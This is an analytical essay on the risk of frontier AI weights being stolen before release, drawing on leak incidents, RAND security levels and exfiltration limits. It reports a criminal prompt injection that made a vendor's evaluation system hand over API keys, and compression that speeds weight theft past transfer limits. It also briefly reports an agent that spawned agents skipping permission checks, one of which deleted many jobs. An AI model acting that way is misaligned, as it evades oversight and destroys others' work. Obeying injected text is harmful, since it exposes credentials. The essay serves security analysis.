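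People wanted LLaMA because they could run and change it themselves, not because its abilities were unique. ChatGPT was already public, and GPT-4 came out 11 days after the leak. Exclusive access to LLaMA was therefore worth little. In July 2023, Meta itself stopped restricting such files and published the weights of LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

The second leak was of a model made by the French company Mistral. On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed a few days later that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company trace a leak.

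Mensch also wrote that pretraining of this model finished on the day Mistral released its first model, 27 September 2023. The leak therefore came 123 days after pretraining ended. For the other incidents, there are no public dates from which to calculate this interval.

The Meta and Mistral leaks did not require a break-in, because both companies had already given the model weights to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic normally give testers and partners access through an online service instead of giving them the weights. The two leaks show how easily weights spread once a developer hands out copies, but they provide little evidence of how hard it is to steal weights from a developer's own servers.

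### The key to xAI's internal models

In July 2025, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked an API key that gave access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). An API key is a secret code that a program sends to get access to an online service. Anyone who has the key can use the service until the owner cancels it.

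They do not mention anyone misusing this access, and it would not have let anyone copy the weights. The number of models may also make the incident sound worse than it was. Companies keep old and experimental versions, so it is unclear how many of the 52 could do anything that xAI's public models could not. But the person responsible worked for the government, not for xAI, so people outside a company may still be able to reach models it calls internal.

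### The Mythos Preview intrusion

A handful of people in a private online forum started using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The public learned of this on 21 April from Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

The group used a private Discord channel to gather information on unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). To use Mythos Preview, it needed the model's web address and a login to a system that could reach the model.

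SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the login came from a member of the group who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models, with help from details exposed in an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI.

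The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it almost certainly had access to the model. Bloomberg's source said that the group used Mythos Preview regularly but not for hacking, reportedly to avoid detection. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic first said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign of the activity spreading further. It published more details on 14 August in its second Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors were using models beyond their assigned work. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, whose staff write and rate answers for use in training, and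 had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key.

This route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview could be reached through it for about two of them, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken weights or customer data, or entered its core networks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the contractors did not go through the service Anthropic's customers use.

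The two accounts probably describe the same incident, although neither summary connects these contractors with the Discord group. Both involve a vendor in April and about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. The press described a login and a guess, while Anthropic described a flaw and a key, but these could be the same steps described differently.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. This was probably out of date by then if Anthropic had shut the group out within 90 minutes of a tip. Bloomberg's source may have been describing the situation before Anthropic knew about the access.

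Anthropic took about two weeks to notice the breach, but reacted quickly once it knew. In that time, a more hostile group could have used the model to search other people's software for flaws, almost all of which were still unpatched. The intruders apparently chose not to. They could only connect to the model, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This is reasonable as a general point, but in this case the access seems to have come through a contractor that worked on Anthropic's models, not through one of the partners. Lindner also thought that if a random forum had got in, China already had too, but he offered no direct evidence. A state's hackers could presumably have got in the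 same way, but that would have let them use the model, not copy its weights.

### A criminal search for an unreleased Claude

At least one criminal group has looked for an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated group that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one of those intrusions, the group stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data.

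The group then turned to the AI industry. It fed text containing malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated system for running evaluations. The system followed the instructions and gave the group its credentials, including the vendor's API keys for models from several developers. The group used these keys to run models on the vendor's accounts, both to continue its attack on the vendor and to attack other targets.

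It then repeated the technique against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with small changes for each target. Its stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. The keys it stole belonged to Anthropic's customers, and it did not get into Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic dates these attacks only to between December 2025 and August 2026 and does not name the model the group wanted. Its account is the only one, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting that the attackers failed. Still, the case is direct evidence that criminals will put effort into getting models before release. This group wanted to use the model and looked for it at companies connected to its developer.

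### Messages, drafts and business records

A hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, as Delaney and Acharya recount. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intrusion took place in early 2023 and that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and it believed the hacker was a private individual.

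If the intrusion came before 14 March 2023, GPT-4 was still unreleased at the time. Outsiders don't know whether the messages discussed it.

Anthropic revealed Mythos by accident. Fortune first learned of the model because details about it were in a database that anyone could open, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model*, a vibecodehq blog post that retells Fortune's report of 26 March 2026, describes draft material for a new tier of models above Opus, with large gains in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that a few early-access customers were testing it.

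By that date, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 30 days. The leak exposed no weights, but anyone interested in stealing the model now knew which company had it and roughly what it could do, 12 days before the announcement. The Discord group, which collected this kind of news, may have started looking for the model then, but there is no public evidence for or against this.

Two further incidents came in October 2026. In one, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026), researchers at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that the researchers had not accessed weights or source code and had overstated the risk. AiSeek's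 *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. If so, the company did better than it had with Mythos Preview, although these intruders had always intended to report the breach to it.

In the other incident, TechSpot reported in October, an OpenAI engineer was arrested on the 9th of that month. The engineer allegedly hid a recording device in an executive conference room, and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A recording of executives might reveal release dates or training methods, but it would not contain a model.

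### Why the lack of a known theft proves little

Stealing a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer has to notice the copying itself or the stolen model in use somewhere. Developers have a mixed record of noticing breaches. Anthropic learned of the Mythos Preview intrusion from outside the company, and the intruders had shown a journalist what they were doing, which a spy would not have done.

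The August Risk Report describes another failure that came to light by luck. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, a sign it would not have had if the agent had only copied something.

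Anthropic has separate controls on model weights, so this does not mean that weights could have been stolen unnoticed. But it did not design those controls to stop the most capable state attackers, who have the best reasons to steal a model's weights and keep the theft secret. Anthropic says that no other frontier developer can currently stop these attackers either.

Companies may also know of a theft and not disclose it. OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 intrusion for more than a year, until the press found out. A company that had lost its best model would have more to hide. Disclosure could frighten customers and investors, and investigators might ask the company to stay silent while they work. Outsiders may also not know that a model exists. The August report also disclosed an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic, according to The Next Web,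 has no plans to sell. If someone had stolen that model in July, the public would not have known it existed.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no thefts have occurred. If one theft in five became public, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that the public would have heard of none after three thefts would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

The absence of reported thefts makes it fairly unlikely that hobbyists or ordinary criminals have stolen a leading model. Whoever leaked LLaMA and miqu put the files on public websites, where people noticed them at once, and a criminal selling copies of a leading model would also have trouble keeping it secret for long. The absence of reports is almost no evidence about whether a government has stolen one.

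### When and through whom

Outsiders definitely obtained a specific restricted model, or gained use of it, in three incidents, which involved LLaMA, miqu and Mythos Preview. All three happened after the developer had given access to people outside the company, not in the earlier months when only its staff had the model.

There is good reason to expect this, because each new organisation has its own employees, contractors and software, which the developer does not control. Publicity may matter as well. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was in effect a challenge to get in. The group succeeded on the day of the announcement, so it is impossible to tell whether wider access or publicity mattered more. What was lost seems to have depended on the form of access. Files leaked when developers had shared them, while the group that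 got into Mythos gained the kind of connection Anthropic had provided.

But three cases are a small sample. Even if a leak were equally likely before and after a developer widened access, all three would come after it one time in eight. The sample is also biased, because people who leak a model to the public or show it to a reporter make sure that others find out. A theft during internal testing would more likely be the work of an insider or a spy, who would try to keep it secret. The pattern may therefore partly reflect which breaches become public. The xAI key is also a partial exception, because it gave access to models that the company regarded as internal.

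Some outsiders may also work with a model long before its limited release to partners, because developers use contractors' ratings to train models. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to Claude models through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Throughout that period, the filters against biological weapons and the logging that would have recorded dangerous requests were off. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now thinks there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also concedes that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

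## How the length of the window affects the risk of theft

A longer window gives thieves more time to steal a model before the public can use it. How much this matters depends on how likely a theft is in any given month and how much a thief gains by having the model early.

### Why a thief would want unreleased weights

Delaney and Acharya argue that the timing of a theft determines what a rival country gains from it. A country that steals a model after its release is still behind, because the American developer probably has a better one in-house by then. To catch up, the country would have to steal internal models as soon as they finish training. When they wrote in August 2025, the cost of training a frontier model was approaching $1 billion, and US export controls aimed to keep the necessary chips from China. Theft could therefore be much more attractive than training a model from scratch.

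The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from the first half of 2025, calls theft of unreleased models the real risk to American interests. China's military already uses American open models and would probably use a stolen one. Chinese hackers could use a stolen model to find unknown flaws in software. Chinese AI companies could use it to speed up their research, or distil it into smaller models and sell them at prices American companies could not match.

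These two judgements are probably not independent. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that lists both pieces as related work on its web page for *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a longer IAPS report, Acharya and Delaney add that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop governments.

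An early theft is almost certainly worth more than a late one, but stealing internal models is not the only way for a follower to reach the frontier. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 within four months of o1's release, apparently without stolen weights. After a single theft, the thief falls behind again when the developer finishes its next model, unless it steals that one too or the stolen model makes the thief's own research much faster.

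Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* treats faster research as the main reason to steal a model before release. If an internal model made AI research five times as fast, a lagging country that stole it could overtake its rivals. Without that speedup, Banerjee thinks early access may be worth much less. A thief with few chips could not undercut the developer's prices, and weights reveal a model's structure but little about how the developer trained it. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but probably not if a free model is only a couple of months behind.

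Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because its hacking abilities would have been useful to a thief with no interest in AI research. Banerjee's condition may also hold soon. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as early as 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields including AI.

### Who could steal them

Much of the debate about security at AI companies uses a scale from the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights or get closer to them, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and found that most had been used against other targets. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the security a company would need against each.

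| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these agencies |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The experts it consulted largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do, but agreed much less about what the strongest can do. They also agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

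Companies rarely state their security level. Google wrote that it had aligned its Gemini 2.5 model with SL2. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated in the May talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though some were much further behind. Thiergart also mentioned that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. By about May 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

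Anthropic's account is consistent with that estimate. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, aims for models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but does not promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. Anthropic's defences are close to SL3, or slightly below it, since the company did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry refer to SL4, a higher level than the company itself has reached.

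Anthropic hopes to make most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had become more optimistic. It had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* supports OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs extra protection even before release, but criticizes OpenAI for not specifying the measures. An internal model can also be more dangerous than any model on the market without being Critical. The essay proposes that companies protect every such model against at least the standard operations of state agencies, which would require SL4.

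The theft rate is therefore the sum of the risks from very different attackers. Ordinary criminals probably add little. A government that made stealing a particular model a priority could add much more, and the industry has no defence it trusts against such an attempt.

### The simplest model of the risk

Suppose that the theft rate never changes. If h is the rate per year and T is the length of the window in years, the chance that someone steals the weights during the window is

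1 − e^(−hT)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula comes from multiplying together the chances of getting through each day without a theft. With a 0.029 per cent chance of theft each day, the chance of getting through one day is 0.99971. Multiplying this number by itself 105 times gives about 0.970, so the chance of a theft within 105 days is 3.0 per cent.

Nobody has published a measured theft rate for frontier models, so the table uses three invented ones. The middle column assumes a 10 per cent chance of theft over a year, which makes h about 0.105.

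| Length of the window | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as with GPT-4 | 0.6% | 6.0% | 33% |
| 105 days, as with abilities at Mythos Preview's level | 0.3% | 3.0% | 18% |
| 42 days, as between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement | 0.1% | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| 30 days, the maximum for the US government's review | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

When the rate of theft is low, doubling the length of the window nearly doubles the chance of theft. But the rate matters more than the length, because informed people could easily disagree about the rate by a factor of 50, while the longest window in the table is about seven times as long as the shortest.

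RAND's figures don't give a yearly rate of theft. Experts scored the feasibility of each method of attack from 1 to 5, for a single operation against a company with only basic security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't obtain them. Calculating a yearly rate would also require knowing how many groups try each year and how often a whole operation succeeds. Five independent attempts a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, would give a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one theft, but the number of attempts and the 2 per cent are both guesses.

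The formula also applies after release, because the weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers. If the risk of theft is 10 per cent a year, the chance of a theft within two years is 19 per cent, whether the model spends one month or seven of that time unreleased. Shortening the window mostly reduces the chance that the model is stolen before release, and does little to change the chance that it is ever stolen.

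### Why the theft rate changes

The risk of theft over a given period depends on how many copies of the weights exist, who can read them, and which systems connect to the machines that hold them. RAND's first recommendations were to keep all copies on a few monitored systems and to give fewer people access to the weights. Even if the main copy is secure, an attacker can steal the weights from a forgotten copy with weaker protection.

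All three usually change during the window. At the end of pretraining, the weights are on the training computers and in stored checkpoints. The developer then uses the model internally for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). To do this, it copies the weights to machines that run the model for its staff, and connects the model to more of its software. A limited release may add copies on cloud companies' servers, and a general release usually requires many more machines.

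The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of theft. A thousand employees who use the model through an interface may add less risk than ten engineers who can copy its files.

A long wait can therefore be safer than a short one if there are far fewer copies of the model. If a developer cut the theft rate to a quarter of its usual level, a 105-day wait would carry about the same risk as 26 days at the usual rate. With the invented usual rate of 10 per cent a year, that risk is 0.8 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a 42-day wait without the extra protection.

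A spy who is already inside the developer's network can try to steal the new weights as soon as training ends, so even a short window may be long enough. A criminal group that first hears of the model from a leak may need months to find a way in, and a short window could end before it succeeds. Assuming a constant rate of theft over the window ignores this difference, so it probably overstates how much a shorter window protects against a patient government and understates how much it protects against criminals who start late.

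Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect over time, according to ai.rud.is' account of its August 2026 risk report. The company is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. AI also improves attackers' abilities faster than companies improve their defences. As developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes a relatively more attractive way to get a model without safeguards. A 60-day window in 2027 could therefore be riskier than a 60-day window in 2025, unless security improves enough to compensate.

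### How the value of a stolen model falls

The expected harm from theft is the chance of a theft on each day multiplied by the value to the thief of a copy taken that day, summed over the window. In a 105-day window, a thief who takes the model on the first day can use it for 105 days before the public gets it, while one who takes it the day before release has only one day.

If thefts are equally likely throughout the window, the average thief has half of it left. The expected amount of exclusive use is therefore roughly the chance of theft multiplied by half the length of the window. At the invented rate of 10 per cent a year, this gives:

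| Length of the window | Chance of theft | Average exclusive use after a theft | Expected exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.0% | 106 days | 6.4 days |
| 105 days | 3.0% | 52 days | 1.6 days |
| 42 days | 1.2% | 21 days | 0.25 days |
| 30 days | 0.9% | 15 days | 0.13 days |

The seven-month window is about seven times as long as the 30-day one, but gives thieves almost 50 times as much expected exclusive use. Harm that builds up with each day of use, such as the damage from a long hacking campaign, therefore grows much faster than the chance of theft as the window lengthens. If a thief needs only a few days, for example to find flaws in a list of important programs, the harm is closer to proportional to the window's length.

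A stolen copy still has some value after general release, because the thief can use it without safeguards or monitoring and did not have to pay to train it. These advantages last until anyone can download a model that is just as good.

Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones vary. Epoch AI's average for general ability, measured from January to May 2026, is four months if an open-weight model only has to score close enough to the closed one that chance could explain the difference, and six months if it has to score higher. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page collecting its research on the subject, gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026. This is its latest estimate and the most relevant one for models that companies withhold because of their hacking skills.

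Two government institutes tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. UK AISI found that it matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. US CAISI judged it similar to a closed model from February in cyber abilities and to one from December 2025 in overall abilities. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found a larger gap on tests with private questions.

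| Source | Ability | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| US CAISI, 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| US CAISI, 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
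| *How far behind are open models* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests probably arises because developers of open models work harder to improve their scores on the public ones. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its general estimate may be too low. Another reason is that leading companies do not always release their best models, so the comparison omits some of the models a thief would most want.

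A writer at ai.rud.is considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Claude Mythos 5. If this were right, a stolen copy of Mythos 5 would have been worth little by August. But this is one person's opinion, and Epoch AI's measurements put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

GLM-5.3 shows that the premium on hacking abilities is shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per exploit. This is easier than the task that made Mythos Preview famous, because a published fix reveals a lot about the flaw. Still, by then anyone could download a model with some of the abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

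Suppose someone steals a model with strong hacking abilities at the start of a 105-day window, and an open-weight equivalent appears six to seven months after the model's release. The thief then has the model about ten months before anyone can download an equivalent. With a 30-day window, the lead is seven to eight months. In both cases, most of the lead comes from the time rivals need to catch up after the release. Even if the developer released the model immediately, a thief who wanted a version without safeguards would still gain a lot by stealing it.

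The premium on abilities that a company reserves for vetted users continues after general release. Anthropic has no plans to sell the internal model called "Model 2" in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so that model has no release date. Its premium lasts until Anthropic or a rival releases another model that is as good, and nobody can say when that will happen.

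### Limits on outbound data

A longer window also gives a thief more time to copy the weights over a network. RAND noted in 2024 that the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes, which makes the transfer easier to detect or prevent than the theft of a few documents. Because the weights are so large, a developer can hinder theft by limiting how much data leaves the systems that hold them.

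Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day. Even a thief who used the whole allowance every day would need 100 days to copy the complete file. With a 42-day window, the thief would have at most 42 per cent of the file on the day of release. The copying could continue, but it would end at least 58 days after the public gained access to the model. With a 105-day window, a thief who started in the first five days could have the complete file before the release.

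Developers do not publish their actual limits, so these numbers are only an illustration. Anthropic has used such limits since at least May 2025, when its report on its stronger security standard listed them among the measures against attackers other than governments. The company enforces them in its network software, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, while SL4 requires limits built into the hardware. An intruder who gains control of the network might be able to change a limit set in software.

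Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that compression could shorten the transfer of stolen weights from months to days. A data transfer limit that looks safe for the full file may therefore be too high, and a window shorter than the calculated transfer time may not protect developers.

Slowing a thief down still helps, because it gives the developer more time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 100 days has a 37 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 10 days has a 90 per cent chance. At 5 per cent a day, the figures fall to 0.6 per cent and 60 per cent. Good monitoring and a tight limit that slows the thief are therefore much more effective together than either is alone.

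Before release, a developer can probably set a tighter limit on how much data leaves the model's servers, because only staff and testers are using the model. After release, the limit has to leave room for answers to millions of customers. If the developer does set a tighter limit before release, theft over the network could be harder during the window than after it. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying a copy out of the building on a storage device.

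## Does longer safety testing add to the risk?

The argument that longer testing adds to the risk is that it delays release, which gives thieves more time to steal a model that nobody outside the company has. By this reasoning, a developer that gave its testers three more weeks would learn more about the model but would also run a greater risk of having it stolen.

The argument that longer testing adds to the risk of theft leaves out that thieves can also steal the weights after release, so a delay partly replaces risk after release with risk before it. The argument also assumes that testing is what delays the release, and that the developer's security stays the same whatever the tests find.

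### What a delay changes

Suppose that a stolen copy stops being useful on a fixed date, the model's retirement date. Until then, the expected harm on any day is the theft rate multiplied by the value of a copy to a thief. Both numbers may change at general release. If the developer postpones the release by a time D, the model spends that much longer unreleased and that much less time on the market. Expected harm then changes by

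D × (rate before × value before − rate after × value after)

where "before" and "after" refer to the release. This is an approximation. It works when thefts are unlikely, and it treats each rate and value as constant.

The theft rate may well rise at release, when the weights usually go onto more machines. If it rises by half, a delay increases the expected harm only when the unreleased model is worth more than 1.5 times as much to a thief as the released one, and reduces it when the ratio is lower.

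The answer changes if the developer delays the model's retirement as well as its release. In the table, the theft rate is 0.10 a year before release and 0.15 after it, a copy of the released model is worth 100 points, and the developer delays the release by one month. All the numbers are invented.

| Value of a copy before release | Retirement date stays the same | Retirement moves back half a month | Retirement moves back a month |
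|---|---|---|---|
| 120 points | −0.25 | +0.38 | +1.00 |
| 150 points | 0 | +0.63 | +1.25 |
| 300 points | +1.25 | +1.88 | +2.50 |

If a one-month delay in release also moves retirement back by a month, the model spends just as long on the market. The delay then always adds harm, because it adds a month of risk. If retirement moves back by only half the delay, the break-even value of an unreleased model falls from 1.5 times that of a released one to 0.75 times. An unreleased model is very unlikely to be worth less than that, so a delay still almost always adds harm.

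A model should count as retired when anyone can download an equally good one, because a stolen copy then loses most of its value. The end of sales is the wrong date to use, since a company may keep the weights for years afterwards. Retirement therefore depends mainly on rivals' research and chips, and rivals keep working whether or not this developer releases anything. They also learn from a released model and can distil it, so a later release probably slows them down somewhat. My guess is that retirement comes later by part of the delay, which makes the 1.5 figure too favourable to delaying release.

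The value of an unreleased model to a thief also varies a lot. A model that is only slightly better than a public one is worth little more before release than after. Mythos Preview was probably worth far more than 1.5 times as much in April 2026, because no public model could build exploits nearly as well.

General release does not, however, make a stolen copy less valuable to a thief who wants the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users of Mythos 5.1. It probably increases the number of machines that hold a copy. If the model's retirement date is fixed, delaying such a release would therefore slightly reduce the risk of theft.

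The formula leaves out the extra exclusive use that a delay gives a thief who already has the model. Doubling a 30-day window, for example, roughly quadruples the expected exclusive use, and two thirds of the increase comes from thefts in the first 30 days, before the delay starts. If harm grows with each day of exclusive use, the formula therefore understates the harm from a delay.

### How much of the wait is testing

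A test adds to the wait only if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner. Post-training, product work and internal use take time anyway, and testing often happens alongside them. For example, METR's 15 days of work on o3 took place within the 117 days between OpenAI's announcement of the model and its release.

Internal use exposes the model to theft during much of the time between training and release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos "during the later stages of its development". Cutting the final tests by a week would have removed one week from a much longer period in which many people and programs were already using the model.

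In the best-documented long waits of 2026, testing seems to have caused less delay than the response to what the tests found. Anthropic's first review of Mythos Preview took 24 hours, but Anthropic then kept the model off general sale because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI had its alarming results for Astra by 6 August and spent much of the next four weeks strengthening safeguards. Shorter testing would have avoided these delays only if it had missed the problems.

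*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extending this to the 20 business days in the EU's guidance would add at most three weeks to the wait before release. If the chance of theft is 10 per cent a year, the chance of a theft in those three weeks is 0.6 per cent. If half of the extra testing overlapped with other work, the chance would be 0.3 per cent.

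According to the same paper, testers who have three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using existing tests and simple attacks. They rarely have time to design new tests, build software that brings out the model's full abilities, or repeat a test that failed, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The paper assumes that the number of testers stays the same, so more weeks mean more hours of expert work. A company could get some of the same benefit by paying for more testers.

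### How outside testers get access

Testing would add much more to the risk if every tester received a copy of the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide access into three kinds:

| Access | What testers can do | How it could help a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes without the usual safety filters | Many answers can be used for distillation |
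| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, or fine-tune the model on their own data | Internal values can reveal the model's size and structure |
| White-box | See and change the model's internal workings in full | Testers may be able to reconstruct parts of the weights, or copy them if they have the files |

A developer can give testers deep access without handing over the model's files. It can let them examine the model's internal workings through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or invite them to work at its offices. An interface that reveals a lot still carries some risk, because testers may be able to work out parts of the model from what they see.

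Testers have mostly had black-box access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), GPT-5's outside testers, who included US CAISI and UK AISI, had access to the model only through an interface. In some cases, they could use versions without safety filters or without the training that teaches a model to refuse. These testers could get dangerous answers from the model but did not hold its weights.

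Each tester adds accounts that someone else could steal or misuse. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks of different kinds of access for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drawing on three workshops and consultations with experts that involved 39 people in all. They rate the risk of model theft as medium when testers can only send requests, mainly because of distillation, and as high when testers can read the model's internals, because someone could then copy the weights directly.

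These ratings are informed opinions, not measurements, and the report describes some of the threats as hypothetical. Google supported the project, and AI companies took part in the workshops. But the difference between the two ratings makes sense and fits the Mythos Preview intrusion, in which the group could use the model but not copy it.

Hurel and colleagues also warn that access can stay open after a test ends. A tester who needs an account for four weeks may still have it a year later, and any weakness in the tester's own security would still expose the model. They recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, and a check of each tester's security before the developer grants access. Automatic expiry makes the risk from testers' accounts depend on how long the tests last, whereas even a one-week test can otherwise create a permanent way in for attackers.

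### Whether government testers hold weights

There is no public evidence that any government tester holds the weights of a leading closed model, but the public record does not rule it out.

CAISI is the most likely exception. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI models with few or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

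Classified computer systems are usually cut off from the internet. To test a model on one, officials need either a copy of the weights on that system or a specially protected connection to the developer's servers. Neither NIST nor the executive order of June 2026 specifies which they use, and the framework that could clarify this has not yet been published.

If the government holds a copy, the 30 days matter less than what happens to the copy afterwards, because it can be stolen separately from the original for as long as it exists.

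Britain discloses even less about individual models. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government does not comment on which models it has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's testers (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

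Leaving out an outside tester removes a few accounts that someone could abuse. But if the tester never had the model's weights, leaving them out does almost nothing to protect the weights from theft, and the developer loses an independent check.

### Two arguments against relying on tests before release

METR tests models before release, but it argued in January 2025 that such tests do little to prevent theft. A powerful AI model can harm the public before anyone outside the company uses it, since a thief needs only the weights. METR thinks laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before any product exists, are a better comparison than car makers. Car makers crash-test a car before selling it because most of the danger is to the people who will use it.

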